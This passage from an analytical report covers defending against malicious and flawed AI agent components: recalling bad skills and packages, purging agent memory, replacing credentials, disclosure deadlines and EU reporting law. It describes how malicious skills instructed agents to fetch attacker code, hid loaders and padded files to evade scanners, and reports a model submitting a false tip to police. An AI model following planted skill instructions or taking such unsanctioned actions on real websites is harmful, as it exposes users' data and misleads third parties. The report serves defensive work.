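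Limits on the blocklist reduce the risk of misuse but don't remove it. The list should only be able to disable components, never install a replacement, and each entry should name the affected versions and give a public reason. Users could also be allowed to override blocks on their own machines. Firefox allows this for its milder kind of block but not for its stricter one. Allowing it for every block would protect users if the list were misused, but an attacker could then persuade them to switch malware back on.

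Remote disabling seems justified for confirmed malware if the block is limited to the bad versions and can be reversed. If each user has to decide, most people who never see the warning will keep the malicious component. Such a system can work at a large scale, as it has in the browsers. However, an application can't recall a skill that someone copied into another project, and malware with the user's permissions may be able to edit the application's settings and switch itself back on.

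### What the component leaves behind

The malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.8 contained a start-up file. According to Boost Security, this file ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Removing the Cursor plugin that had brought in the library could therefore leave the malware active in the same Python installation. Cleaning up also required finding and deleting the start-up file, or rebuilding the whole installation from clean versions.

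In the skills' setup guide, the July attacker told agents to download the attacker's own copy of Paperclip, which had a separate malicious loader in its server code. Deleting a skill did not delete that copy. From 30 July, a second loader ran whenever someone installed the copy's dependencies. The skills also referred to one another, and the attacker had put the guide in seven places in the repository, so removing one skill could leave the agent with access to the same command.

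A machine may have run the malware even if the downloaded program is no longer there. The command in the guide deleted the program as soon as it had run, and the loader in the server code deleted it after 60 seconds. The loader also left a small marker file in each working folder with the time of its first run. The marker is named .tsbuildinfo, which resembles the names of files that ordinary programming tools create, so investigators should look inside it. The command in the guide left no marker, so the absence of one doesn't rule out the malware either.

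### Instructions that survive in memory

Many agents store facts and instructions from earlier sessions in a separate memory, and uninstalling a component may leave that memory unchanged. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether agents still follow revoked rules. The rules were company policies rather than skills, but an agent could also have saved part of a skill's instructions in its memory.

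The researchers stored an old policy and its replacement in five memory systems. In one case, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software and the replacement did not. They then asked the agent an ordinary question and let it choose between a safe action and the one the old policy allowed. They repeated this ten times for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

A system called Graphiti returned the revoked policy in its normal configuration. Another, mem0, did so only after the researchers turned off its standard filter. With these two configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Both systems had marked the old policy as revoked, but the model received two contradictory policies without that mark, with the revoked one first.

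In one scenario, the revoked record was a direct instruction to grant access, and agents followed it in 115 of 180 trials (64%). This scenario is especially relevant to skills because they usually contain instructions rather than policies.

Telling the models to ignore outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%. A filter that kept revoked records away from the model reduced it to zero. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, with no clear link to general ability. Newer models might do better, but they still can't use a mark that the memory system doesn't pass to them.

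Relying on the memory system to detect a revocation in ordinary text is also risky. When given the old and new policies as plain text, Graphiti marked the old one as revoked in only four of the nine scenarios. Zep, which uses the same technology, did so in six, and the other three systems did so in none. Telling an agent in conversation that a skill is no longer in use may therefore change nothing in its memory.

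Shen and colleagues built their own filter, which also looks for contradictions between records. An early version guessed which record was newer from the order of the search results. On one system, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the share of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it can't tell which is older, and reports the conflict. Once a malicious skill has been removed, there may be no newer record to contradict its old instruction, so it is safer to search the memory for text from the skill and delete it, or to restore a copy of the memory from before the installation.

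### Replacing credentials and confirming the result

The July malware searched for credentials in up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine and in 108 on Windows, including the settings of AI coding tools. Zenity Labs advises replacing every credential the malware could have reached unless an investigation rules out that it ran. PyPI notes that its upload tokens stay valid for a long time, so a thief can use one months later. Many projects can avoid this by publishing with short-lived tokens, which a thief would have to use almost immediately.

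The best solution is to cancel the old keys at once from a clean machine and put new ones only on machines that have been cleaned. Leaving an old key valid until the clean-up is finished gives the thief more time to use it, and a new key on a machine where LiteLLM's start-up file still runs can be stolen the next time Python starts. If an important service depends on a key, its operator can move the service to a clean machine before cancelling the key.

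Changing passwords may not be enough either. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. Some services keep these sessions open after a password change, so the owner should also end them and revoke the agent's access to other applications.

Investigators can use network logs to see how far an attack got. In the July case, a machine that sent a request to the address delivering the malicious program had at least tried to fetch it. If the machine later uploaded something to the attacker's collection address, it had probably sent out data. Zenity Labs advises against searching by IP address alone. The attacker's server had several IP addresses within a week, so investigators should also match the server's name and the time.

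To confirm a recall, it is not enough to repeat the search that found the copies, because that search will miss the same machines again. Two different searches give an idea of how many are missing. Suppose that a software inventory finds the component on 70 machines and network logs find it on 50, with 40 machines in both lists. Together they identify 80. If the two methods miss machines independently, the estimated total is

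70 × 50 / 40 ≈ 88

so about eight affected machines are probably still unknown. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same machines, such as private laptops that rarely connect to the company's network. Machines that nobody can reach should stay on the list as open cases until someone has checked them.

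## Reporting and publishing flaws

Most steps of a recall can't start until someone reports the problem. A researcher, employer or user who finds a bad component can tell its maintainer privately, tell the registry or publish the details. The right choice depends mainly on whether the author made a mistake or is the attacker.

### Why malware and accidental flaws need different rules

Writing to the author of a malicious component warns the attacker. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, deleted the package after Koi contacted them. Secrecy has no benefit here, because the attacker already knows about the malware and users don't. It is better to save a copy as evidence, report the component to the registry and publish a list of the affected versions at once.

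If an attacker has hijacked an honest project, the maintainer needs to know too, through a channel the attacker doesn't control. The project's public issue page is a poor choice because the attacker may be able to close the report, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

Usually only the maintainer can fix an accidental flaw in a component. The registry may not act on the flaw itself. For example, the MCP Registry leaves flawed servers listed, and ClawHub passes such reports on to the publisher. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists may also reveal it to attackers.

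A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that attackers who know about a flaw attack every user who hasn't taken precautions. Let *r* be the probability that they find it on their own before the fix, and *s* the share of users who would protect themselves in time if the finder published today. Publishing exposes a share 1 − s of the users for certain, while keeping quiet exposes all of them with probability *r*. Publishing at once is better if

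1 − s < r

For malware, *r* is 1, so publishing helps even if only a few users act on it. For a flaw that attackers have a 10% chance of finding, more than 90% of users would have to protect themselves in time for publishing to help. At the usual pace of patching, only about 3% would have acted before the first attacker reached the Langflow decoys. Attackers also tend to use a secret flaw sparingly to avoid revealing it, which is another reason to wait before publishing.

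Once attackers are exploiting an accidental flaw, *r* is 1 for that flaw too. Google wants action within seven days then, because attackers compromise more devices or accounts each day the flaw stays secret. Even a week is long for an agent component that anyone can reach over the internet.

### The case for a 90-day limit

An embargo without an end date gives the maintainer little reason to hurry. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the end date, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never repaired.

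Project Zero then gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it published the details even without a fix. By July 2025 it had done this for only 95 of 2,131 flaws. It reports that vendors fixed 95.5% before the deadline, including repairs made in a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since Project Zero introduced the grace period in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks.

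One vendor responded to reports 40% faster after seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so some of the gain probably came from making other finders wait longer.

Project Zero considers the danger of publishing a few unfixed flaws small because its reports typically describe one flaw in a chain of several, and an attacker needs a lot of work to build the rest. This reasoning applies less well to agent components. A single web request was enough to exploit Langflow, and Project Zero says that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that need little further work.

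### Shorter limits

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix existed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions apply to flaws already under attack or already public, to vendors who ask for earlier publication and, rarely, to hardware.

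Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the dates of its 2026 reports, so it is possible to estimate how many fixes would have met these limits. On 3 November, 55 flaws had a dated fix and 50 were still open, including six past their deadline. The list has two more closed reports without a fix date, which the following calculation leaves out:

| Limit | Share of the 55 fixed flaws repaired in time | Kaplan-Meier estimate for all 105 |
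|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 21% |
| 60 days | 64% | 43% |
| 90 days | 95% | 79% |

The median time to fix is 42 days for the fixed flaws alone and 71 days with the open ones included. Both figures rest on fewer independent cases than the number of flaws, because Apple received 44 of the 105 reports and released eight of its fixes on one day. Vendors also knew they had 90 days, and some would have worked faster with less time. Still, a 30-day limit would require a large change. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

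Project Zero is shortening its disclosure deadline in steps because vendors objected to an abrupt change. They said it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also expected companies to fix flaws with short deadlines before more serious ones, and some companies to stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline.

The new rule also changes how long users have to update before the details come out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which it replaces, they had 30 days from the fix if it arrived on time:

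| Day of the fix | Old rule | New 90-day rule | 30-day rule from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| 50 | 30 days | 40 days | Details come out 20 days before the fix |
| 85 | 30 days | 5 days | Details come out 55 days before the fix |

For now, users gain time if their software is repaired quickly and lose time if it is repaired slowly. Silvanovich argues that the old 30 days had come to give false comfort, because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. This is especially easy with open-source components, since anyone can read the change. Their maintainers should therefore prepare the fix privately and release it together with the advisory. GitHub offers a temporary private copy of the repository for this.

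### How likely attackers are to find the same flaw

A long embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. If they have a chance *m* of finding it in any 30 days, the probability that they find it during an embargo of *D* days is

1 − (1 − m)^(D/30)

| Chance per 30 days | 30-day embargo | 60-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
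| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% |

The right length for an embargo depends heavily on how often different finders discover the same flaw. If the rate is 1%, a 90-day embargo carries little risk, but at 30%, attackers will probably know about the flaw before the embargo ends. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that, as models improve, different finders increasingly discover the same flaws. Silvanovich also expects this, but neither gives a rate.

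### Fast attackers and silent maintainers

The Langflow advisory came out only 19 days after the report, before a working release was available, so the case isn't evidence that a 90-day embargo is too long. A shorter embargo would have made this worse, but testing the fix against the exploit before publication would have helped.

A better argument against a long embargo is that some maintainers never answer, and an embargo protects nobody if nobody is working on a fix. Anthropic's dashboard of flaws found by its Claude models lists 5,087 that it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 (71%) and patched 629 (12%).

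Maintainers may eventually fix more than 12% of the reported flaws, because many of the reports were recent. Some reports may also be mistaken, as 3,225 were sent without an independent check. But about 1,450 reports had no recorded answer, a much larger share than the 3 in 53 that Shi and colleagues found for public reports about tool servers. Maintainers may respond more readily when users can see the report, or they may have received too many private reports to answer.

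Finding the right person to report a flaw to can also be difficult. According to *Exposed by Design*, tool servers had no standard channel for reporting flaws at the time of the study's tests in July 2026. The researcher reported the flaws through GitHub's advisory system under a 90-day embargo.

Project Zero has also tried a middle way between secrecy and full publication. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Companies that build on the product can then prepare for a fix.

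An early warning that only names a small tool server might still reveal too much, because an attacker can use a language model to search a few hundred lines of code for the flaw in minutes. Knowing that there is a flaw somewhere in a system as large as Android is little help to an attacker. Early warnings about small servers therefore suit those that users can switch off, which they may have to do anyway if the maintainer has disappeared.

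### The AI laboratories' policies

AI laboratories now find flaws in such numbers that their policies affect many maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) take different approaches:

| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None |
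| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | No fixed rule |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, and possibly 7 more | OpenAI may publish |
| No answer | Outside coordinator after 15 days; publication at the limit | OpenAI may publish or tell the authorities |
| After a fix | Full technical details usually 30 days later | Usually publishes only with consent |

OpenAI's approach gives maintainers more control but less reason to hurry, much like the arrangement Google's researchers gave up. Anthropic's stated limits are stricter, but it was still holding back reports on high and critical flaws that had passed its existing 90-day deadline, and in November 2026 it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long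 as the new one. A deadline can speed up repairs only if maintainers expect the finder to publish when it passes.

The new limits don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz notes that Anthropic didn't say what deadline applies to those findings. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of findings, and to include a suggested patch where possible.

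Anthropic has asked finders to wait longer before publishing flaws that they report to it. In a version of its policy on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, it asks them to publish nothing about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

These policies are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed legal reporting deadlines since 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, including software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that someone is actively exploiting and any incident with a severe impact on the product's security.

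| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the full notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The platform was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the report goes to the manufacturer's national incident response team and to ENISA. The team passes it on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available,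 but can delay doing so in exceptional cases.

Article 14(8) of the Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and tell them what they can do, where appropriate in machine-readable form. Unlike the reports to the authorities, this duty has no deadline in hours.

Most authors of free components have no reporting duty. The European Commission does not treat free and open-source software as a commercial activity if its maker earns nothing from it, and people who contribute code to someone else's project are not covered either. Someone who publishes a skill as a hobby can therefore learn of an attack and legally tell nobody. A company that sells an agent application with that skill built in is a manufacturer and would have to report an exploited flaw in its product.

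The open-source steward, an organisation that supports such software over a long period without selling it, falls between these two. OpenSSF tells stewards that they have lighter duties than manufacturers but must still report. It is unclear whether the reporting duty has begun. ENISA includes stewards in its guide to the rules in force since September, but Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for the article on stewards. A foundation that maintains tool servers would be wise to start reporting now.

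The Act does little against malicious components, since an attacker won't report their own malware. It can help indirectly when malware gets into an honest manufacturer's product and causes a severe incident.

### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

EU law sets deadlines for makers to report flaws, while the main US scheme sets deadlines for users to repair them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it established in November 2021 through Binding Operational Directive 22-01. Under the directive, each entry must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to repair flaws with a CVE number from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, unless CISA set a different date. Other organisations can follow the list voluntarily.

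A two-week deadline can shorten the residual period considerably. At the pace behind Sysdig's median of 20 days, the share of organisations that would have updated after 14 days is

1 − 2^(−14/20) ≈ 38%

so the deadline speeds up the other 62% if everyone meets it. But it starts only after CISA has evidence of attacks, which is too late for the first victims.

The catalogue also covers few malicious skills and packages, because most of them have no CVE number. An operator who relies on it needs a separate source of malware reports, such as OSV.

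### Whether AI undermines the European scheme

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that the Cyber Resilience Act depends on assumptions that AI has overturned. The European Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared. According to the paper, the assumptions are that people find flaws slowly, that a product's exploitable flaws can be known when it goes on sale, that attacks are rare enough to stand out, and that repairs keep up with discoveries.

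The paper distinguishes rules that "bend" from rules that "break". The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines bend, because manufacturers can still meet them when events come faster. The rule that only actively exploited flaws need reporting breaks, because automated attacks will make exploitation routine. Manufacturers might then see evidence of exploitation everywhere, or nowhere if the attacks leave fainter traces.

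The claim that flaws have become easy to find is well supported. The paper's benchmark results, in which agents solve 13% to 20% of realistic tasks, come from older models and understate how easy it is now. Anthropic's dashboard lists 37,966 possible flaws that its models found in a year. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real.

The evidence that the reporting rule will fail is weaker. The paper cites a median time to exploitation of zero in 2025, but this figure has the same bias as those from the Zero Day Clock. Exploitation can also be recognisable even when it is fast. In the Langflow case, Sysdig could tell simple probes from the theft of keys, and regulators could use a similar distinction to define reliable evidence of exploitation.

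The risk that an attack goes unnoticed is more serious for agent components. A local tool server often keeps no useful logs, and its author cannot see the machines it runs on. Authors cannot report attacks they never learn of, so the number of reports could stay low while attacks increase.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous testing and defence by AI agents instead of one-time certification. In tests, such a system reduced the attacker's success from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. The author works for Alias Robotics and tested tools from its own line of research, so the results show that the approach can work but not that the law should require it. Mayoral-Vilches also predicts that the reporting rule will need official reinterpretation by 2028. The rule has been in force for less than three months, too short a time to judge the prediction.

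### A false tip to the police

Harm from an agent can also go unreported when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in its October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

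The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. If detectives had taken it seriously, they could have spent those two months on a false lead. The police couldn't have known that a model had written it, but Anthropic ran the model and could check what it had sent.

The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Regular checks of what agents send to outside websites would shorten the first delay, and a rule to inform affected people within a day would shorten the second. The EU's duty to report exploited flaws would probably not have applied, because no malicious actor had exploited anything, so anyone who runs agents needs their own rule for such cases. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents similar incidents there but doesn't help affected people learn about incidents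 elsewhere any sooner.

### What a useful notice contains

A private report and a public notice have different readers. OpenAI's reports to maintainers typically include the impact, the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a working demonstration. The maintainer needs all of this to write and test a repair. A public notice should leave out the demonstration at first and tell users how to protect themselves:

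| Part of the notice | Accidental flaw | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | First and last affected versions; components that include the flawed code | Exact versions, file fingerprints, other names and the publisher's account |
| Dates | All five, each marked as known, estimated or unknown | The same, with times in UTC |
| Stopgap | Function to switch off or address to block until users can update | How to stop the component and cut its connections |
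| Remedy | First fixed version, and how someone tested it | Last clean version, if there is one |
| Clean-up | Logs to check for signs of an attack | Files and agent memories to delete, credentials to replace |

The dates let users work out whether they were exposed. Someone who installed LiteLLM on the day of the attack needs the exact times, because the malicious releases were available for only two and a half hours. The publisher usually won't know when the last machine was cleaned by the time the notice comes out, and should say so rather than leave the field empty. The publisher should also correct the notice as new facts emerge and keep the earlier version visible. A reader who relied on the first entries on Langflow would have installed version 1.8.2 and wrongly believed they were safe.

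A finder can record the date it discovered a flaw without revealing the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard lists a hash of each finding, a code computed from the text that can't practically be turned back into it. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash. However, the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Only a copy of the page saved independently by a certain day would prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw by then.

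The notice also needs a machine-readable version so that inventories and agent applications can act on it automatically. The OSV format lacks fields for some of the five dates, so the publisher has to add them. If a skill has no version numbers, the notice needs to give the fingerprint of each bad copy or the commit that introduced the problem. For a remote tool server, the notice should give the period when the operator ran the bad code, so that users can compare it with their own logs.

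## Comparing the remedies on three worked cases

Even a complete notice helps only users who have some way of acting on it, and no single remedy works against every kind of incident. To compare them, take an invented architecture firm called Fernhill, which runs agents on 20 machines, and three invented incidents:

- **A, a flawed tool server:** A researcher discloses an accidental flaw in a tool server that Fernhill uses every day. The maintainer fixes it after 64 days, and Fernhill installs the fix 30 days later. The machines are exposed for 94 days.
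- **B, a malicious skill:** A skill that Fernhill has used for months gets a new version, which sends the attacker a copy of every document the agent opens. Fernhill installs it on the day of its release. Researchers expose it publicly after 21 days, and an employee deletes it by hand 14 days later, after 35 days in use.
- **C, a hijacked package:** Attackers publish a malicious release of a popular package. It is public for 2.5 hours, and Fernhill installs it in that time. It steals credentials at once, and someone at Fernhill notices after 3 days.

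Three of the durations are close to real figures: 64 days for tool servers, 21 days for the July attacker's skills and 2.5 hours for LiteLLM. The others are guesses about a firm without security staff. Case A starts at disclosure, so it leaves out the time when the flaw existed but nobody knew about it.

Nobody at Fernhill has to approve the new version in B. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) examined seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that permissions users have given a tool can stay in force after its code changes.

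### Each remedy alone and together

In the table, "daily matching" means that a program compares Fernhill's components with published advisories once a day and switches off any that match. "Early detection" means that researchers expose the skill in B after 2 days instead of 21.

| Remedy | A: flawed tool server | B: malicious skill | C: hijacked package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 days | 35 days | Theft, noticed after 3 days |
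| 7-day cooldown, security updates exempt | 94 days | 28 days | Prevented |
| 7-day cooldown on every update | 101 days | 28 days | Prevented |
| Daily matching | 0.5 days, then 64 days without the tool | 21.5 days | Theft, noticed after about half a day |
| Early detection | 94 days | 16 days | Theft, noticed after 3 days |
| Cooldown with exemption + daily matching | 0.5 days, then 64 days without the tool | 14.5 days | Prevented |
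| All three | 0.5 days, then 64 days without the tool | Prevented | Prevented |

Comparing the remedies by total days saved would be misleading. Daily matching saves 107 days across A and B, and the cooldown saves only 7. But the 94 days in A may pass without an attack, whereas the theft in C is certain, and only the cooldown prevents it.

A shorter cooldown would also have prevented C. GitHub explains in *The case for a cooldown* that Dependabot's default is three days, partly because of a review of 21 well-known incidents. GitHub also describes a September 2025 attack in which malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages were public for roughly two hours. A three-day cooldown would shorten B only from 35 days to 32. The choice between three days and seven therefore matters mainly for malware found between the third day and the seventh.

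In case A, a cooldown without an exemption adds 7 days because Fernhill's 30 days begin when the update program proposes the fix. A firm that updates on a fixed day each month might lose no time, since the fix could be old enough by then. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that Dependabot's exemption works only if the repository's owner has turned on security updates and the dependency graph and alerts they rely on. A team that hasn't done this may believe it has an exemption and still get its fixes late.

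The missing exemption would do more damage when a flaw's fix comes out together with the advisory. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed research on software flaws, looked at flaws that were listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time to listing was 2 to 5 days. A firm that would otherwise install such a fix the next day would spend those days waiting for the cooldown to end.

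In case C, daily matching shortens the time the thief can use the stolen credentials unnoticed, if an advisory appears within hours. Faster detection by the registry could prevent the theft, but only if it cut a large part of the 2.5 hours. If Fernhill installed the package at a random moment in that time, a takedown after one hour would have had a 60% chance (1.5/2.5) of preventing the installation.

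### When researchers find the skill sooner

In B, the cooldown is the weakest of the three remedies if detection takes 21 days and the strongest if it takes 2:

| Public detection after | No remedy | 7-day cooldown | Daily matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16 days | Prevented | 2.5 days |
| 6 days | 20 days | Prevented | 6.5 days |
| 8 days | 22 days | 15 days | 8.5 days |
| 21 days | 35 days | 28 days | 21.5 days |

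The ranking of the remedies depends on whether researchers expose the skill within seven days. If they do, and the registry removes it at once, the cooldown keeps Fernhill from ever installing it. If they take longer, the cooldown only delays the installation by a week, and the employee still takes 14 days to delete the skill. Daily matching removes almost all of those 14 days, so in that case it is 6.5 days better than the cooldown.

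Used alone, earlier detection shortens exposure more than daily matching only if researchers find the skill within 7.5 days, because the other 14 days of exposure remain. Cutting detection time from 21 days to 10 would leave 24 days of exposure, compared with 21.5 for daily matching.

Two days is an ambitious target for skills, though researchers caught the July attacker's PyPI packages within two hours. A registry could scan every new version on the day of its release. The best scanner in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* missed 7% of malicious skills in one test and about 71% in another. If those skills still took 21 days to come to light, the average time to detection would be

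0.07 × 21 ≈ 1.5 days, or 0.71 × 21 ≈ 15 days

depending on which test is closer to real attacks. Neither average describes a typical skill, because a scan either catches the skill on the first day or leaves it for someone else to find.

The ranking also depends on what the skill does. If it steals credentials the first time the agent uses it, as a package does in case C, deleting it after 14 days instead of 35 makes little difference to Fernhill. Only a cooldown longer than the time to public detection would then prevent the theft. With detection after 21 days, the only remedy in the first table that would prevent it is the combination of all three.

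Some skills keep causing harm after an application has disabled them. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as automatic updaters and set up scheduled jobs on the user's machine. These jobs kept contacting the attacker's server after the user had removed the skill. If the skill in case B did the same, disabling it on day 21.5 would not stop the jobs. If the employee finds and removes the jobs on day 35, automatic disabling gains little, while the cooldown still saves 7 days and early detection saves 19.

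### When the firm can't do without the tool

In case A, daily matching reduces the exposure from 94 days to half a day, but Fernhill has no tool server for the next 64 days. That may be unacceptable if the architects need it for every project. Fernhill could instead leave the server on and install the fix as soon as the daily check reports it. This takes almost no working time and gives 64.5 days of exposure, 29.5 fewer than the original 94.

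What remains is a choice about the 64 days before the fix. Since the exposure and the interruption would last equally long, Fernhill only has to compare one day of each. Suppose that attackers hit one machine per 10,000 machine-days, that each attack costs $50,000, and that the tool saves the firm $300 of work a day. With 20 machines, the expected loss from leaving the tool on is

20 × (1/10,000) × $50,000 = $100 a day

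so Fernhill should leave it on. If attacks become more than three times as frequent, it should switch the tool off. News of active attacks would usually justify that, because the rate can then rise by far more than a factor of three.

Fernhill may not have to give up the whole server. Of the 53 tool-server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 40 took effect when an agent called a tool and 13 when the server registered its tools with the agent. For the first kind, switching off only the flawed operation may be enough. A fix doesn't always restore that operation, since 3 of the 41 repairs in the study removed the feature.

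A faster fix makes automatic disabling easier to accept. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) measured a median of 13.3 days from disclosure to the first recorded fix for 365 flaws that were fixed after disclosure. With a fix after 13 days, A would last 43 days without any remedy, and daily matching would leave Fernhill without the tool for only 13. But that median excludes unfixed flaws and covers many kinds of software, so a fix for a small tool server could easily take longer. Fernhill also shouldn't count on fixes getting faster soon, since *SoK* reports little change in the time from a private report to a fix. In the latest quarter of data from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, the median for 28 fixed flaws was 148 days.

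Automatic disabling is much harder to justify if scanner warnings can trigger it than if it requires a published report of confirmed malware. *Demystifying Detectors* collected the reports that NVIDIA's scanner, skillspector, had produced for 84,560 skills on ClawHub. The scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of them. If Fernhill used 30 typical skills and disabled every one that had such a warning, it would lose about 14, most of them probably harmless.

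### Where a small team should start

A small team should set up a cooldown first, because it takes minutes and prevents case C. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine rather than each project, so that it also applies to packages someone installs in a hurry. It is worth testing the setting by trying to install a package released the day before. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4" in its Dependabot settings, so its cooldown delayed nothing.

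Most skill installers have no cooldown. A team can get much of the same effect by keeping its own copies of the skills it uses and replacing them only with versions that have been public for at least a week. This also prevents a skill from changing without anyone at the firm noticing.

The next job is to compare all installed components with published advisories every day and alert one named person and a deputy to any matches. If that person acts the same day, case A falls from 94 days to about 64.5 and case B from 35 to about 22, without automatic disabling. Most of the benefit in both cases comes from learning about the problem promptly, which a team of five can manage. The alerts need to cover skills as well as packages, which may mean following a registry's own notices in addition to OSV.

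Third, the team should write down which credentials each machine holds and how to replace them. None of the remedies undoes a theft, and the 3 days in C are only the time until Fernhill notices it. If Fernhill then needs another week to work out which keys were on the machine, the thief has 10 days to use them. Removing keys that the agents don't need shortens this list and reduces the loss from a theft.

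Automatic disabling can wait until these three are in place. For a team that reads its alerts every day, it disables a bad component hours sooner on most days and several days sooner over a holiday. It should start with confirmed malware, and a person should decide what to do about accidental flaws such as A.

### Where a registry should start

Faster detection is the first priority for a registry. It cuts 19 of the 35 days in case B, more than either of the other remedies, and it makes users' cooldowns effective.

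A registry can do some of this work without an advanced scanner, by searching every new version for known addresses and phrases and holding back any file that is too large to scan. Unit 42 found two skills, published on ClawHub on 17 May 2026, with the same kind of false installation step that had appeared in over 300 skills of the ClawHavoc campaign. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Another skill, omnicogg, contacted a server already known from earlier attacks, but its author had added 22 MB of filler to the file so that scanners would skip it. According to *Demystifying Detectors*, two other registries ran no scanner: SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, and skills.rest.

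After that, whenever a registry removes a component, it should publish a machine-readable notice that includes the fingerprints of the bad files. In case B, Fernhill used the skill for 14 days after researchers had exposed it. The registry couldn't delete Fernhill's copy, but with a notice, Fernhill's daily check could have found it within a day.

Dated versions that nobody can change afterwards rank third. They save only 7 days in case B while detection takes three weeks, but once the registry finds most malicious skills within a few days, they let a cooldown prevent the installation.

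A registry can do the least about case A. It can show a warning on the server's page and offer researchers a private way to reach the maintainer, but the 64 days depend on the maintainer and the next 30 on the user.
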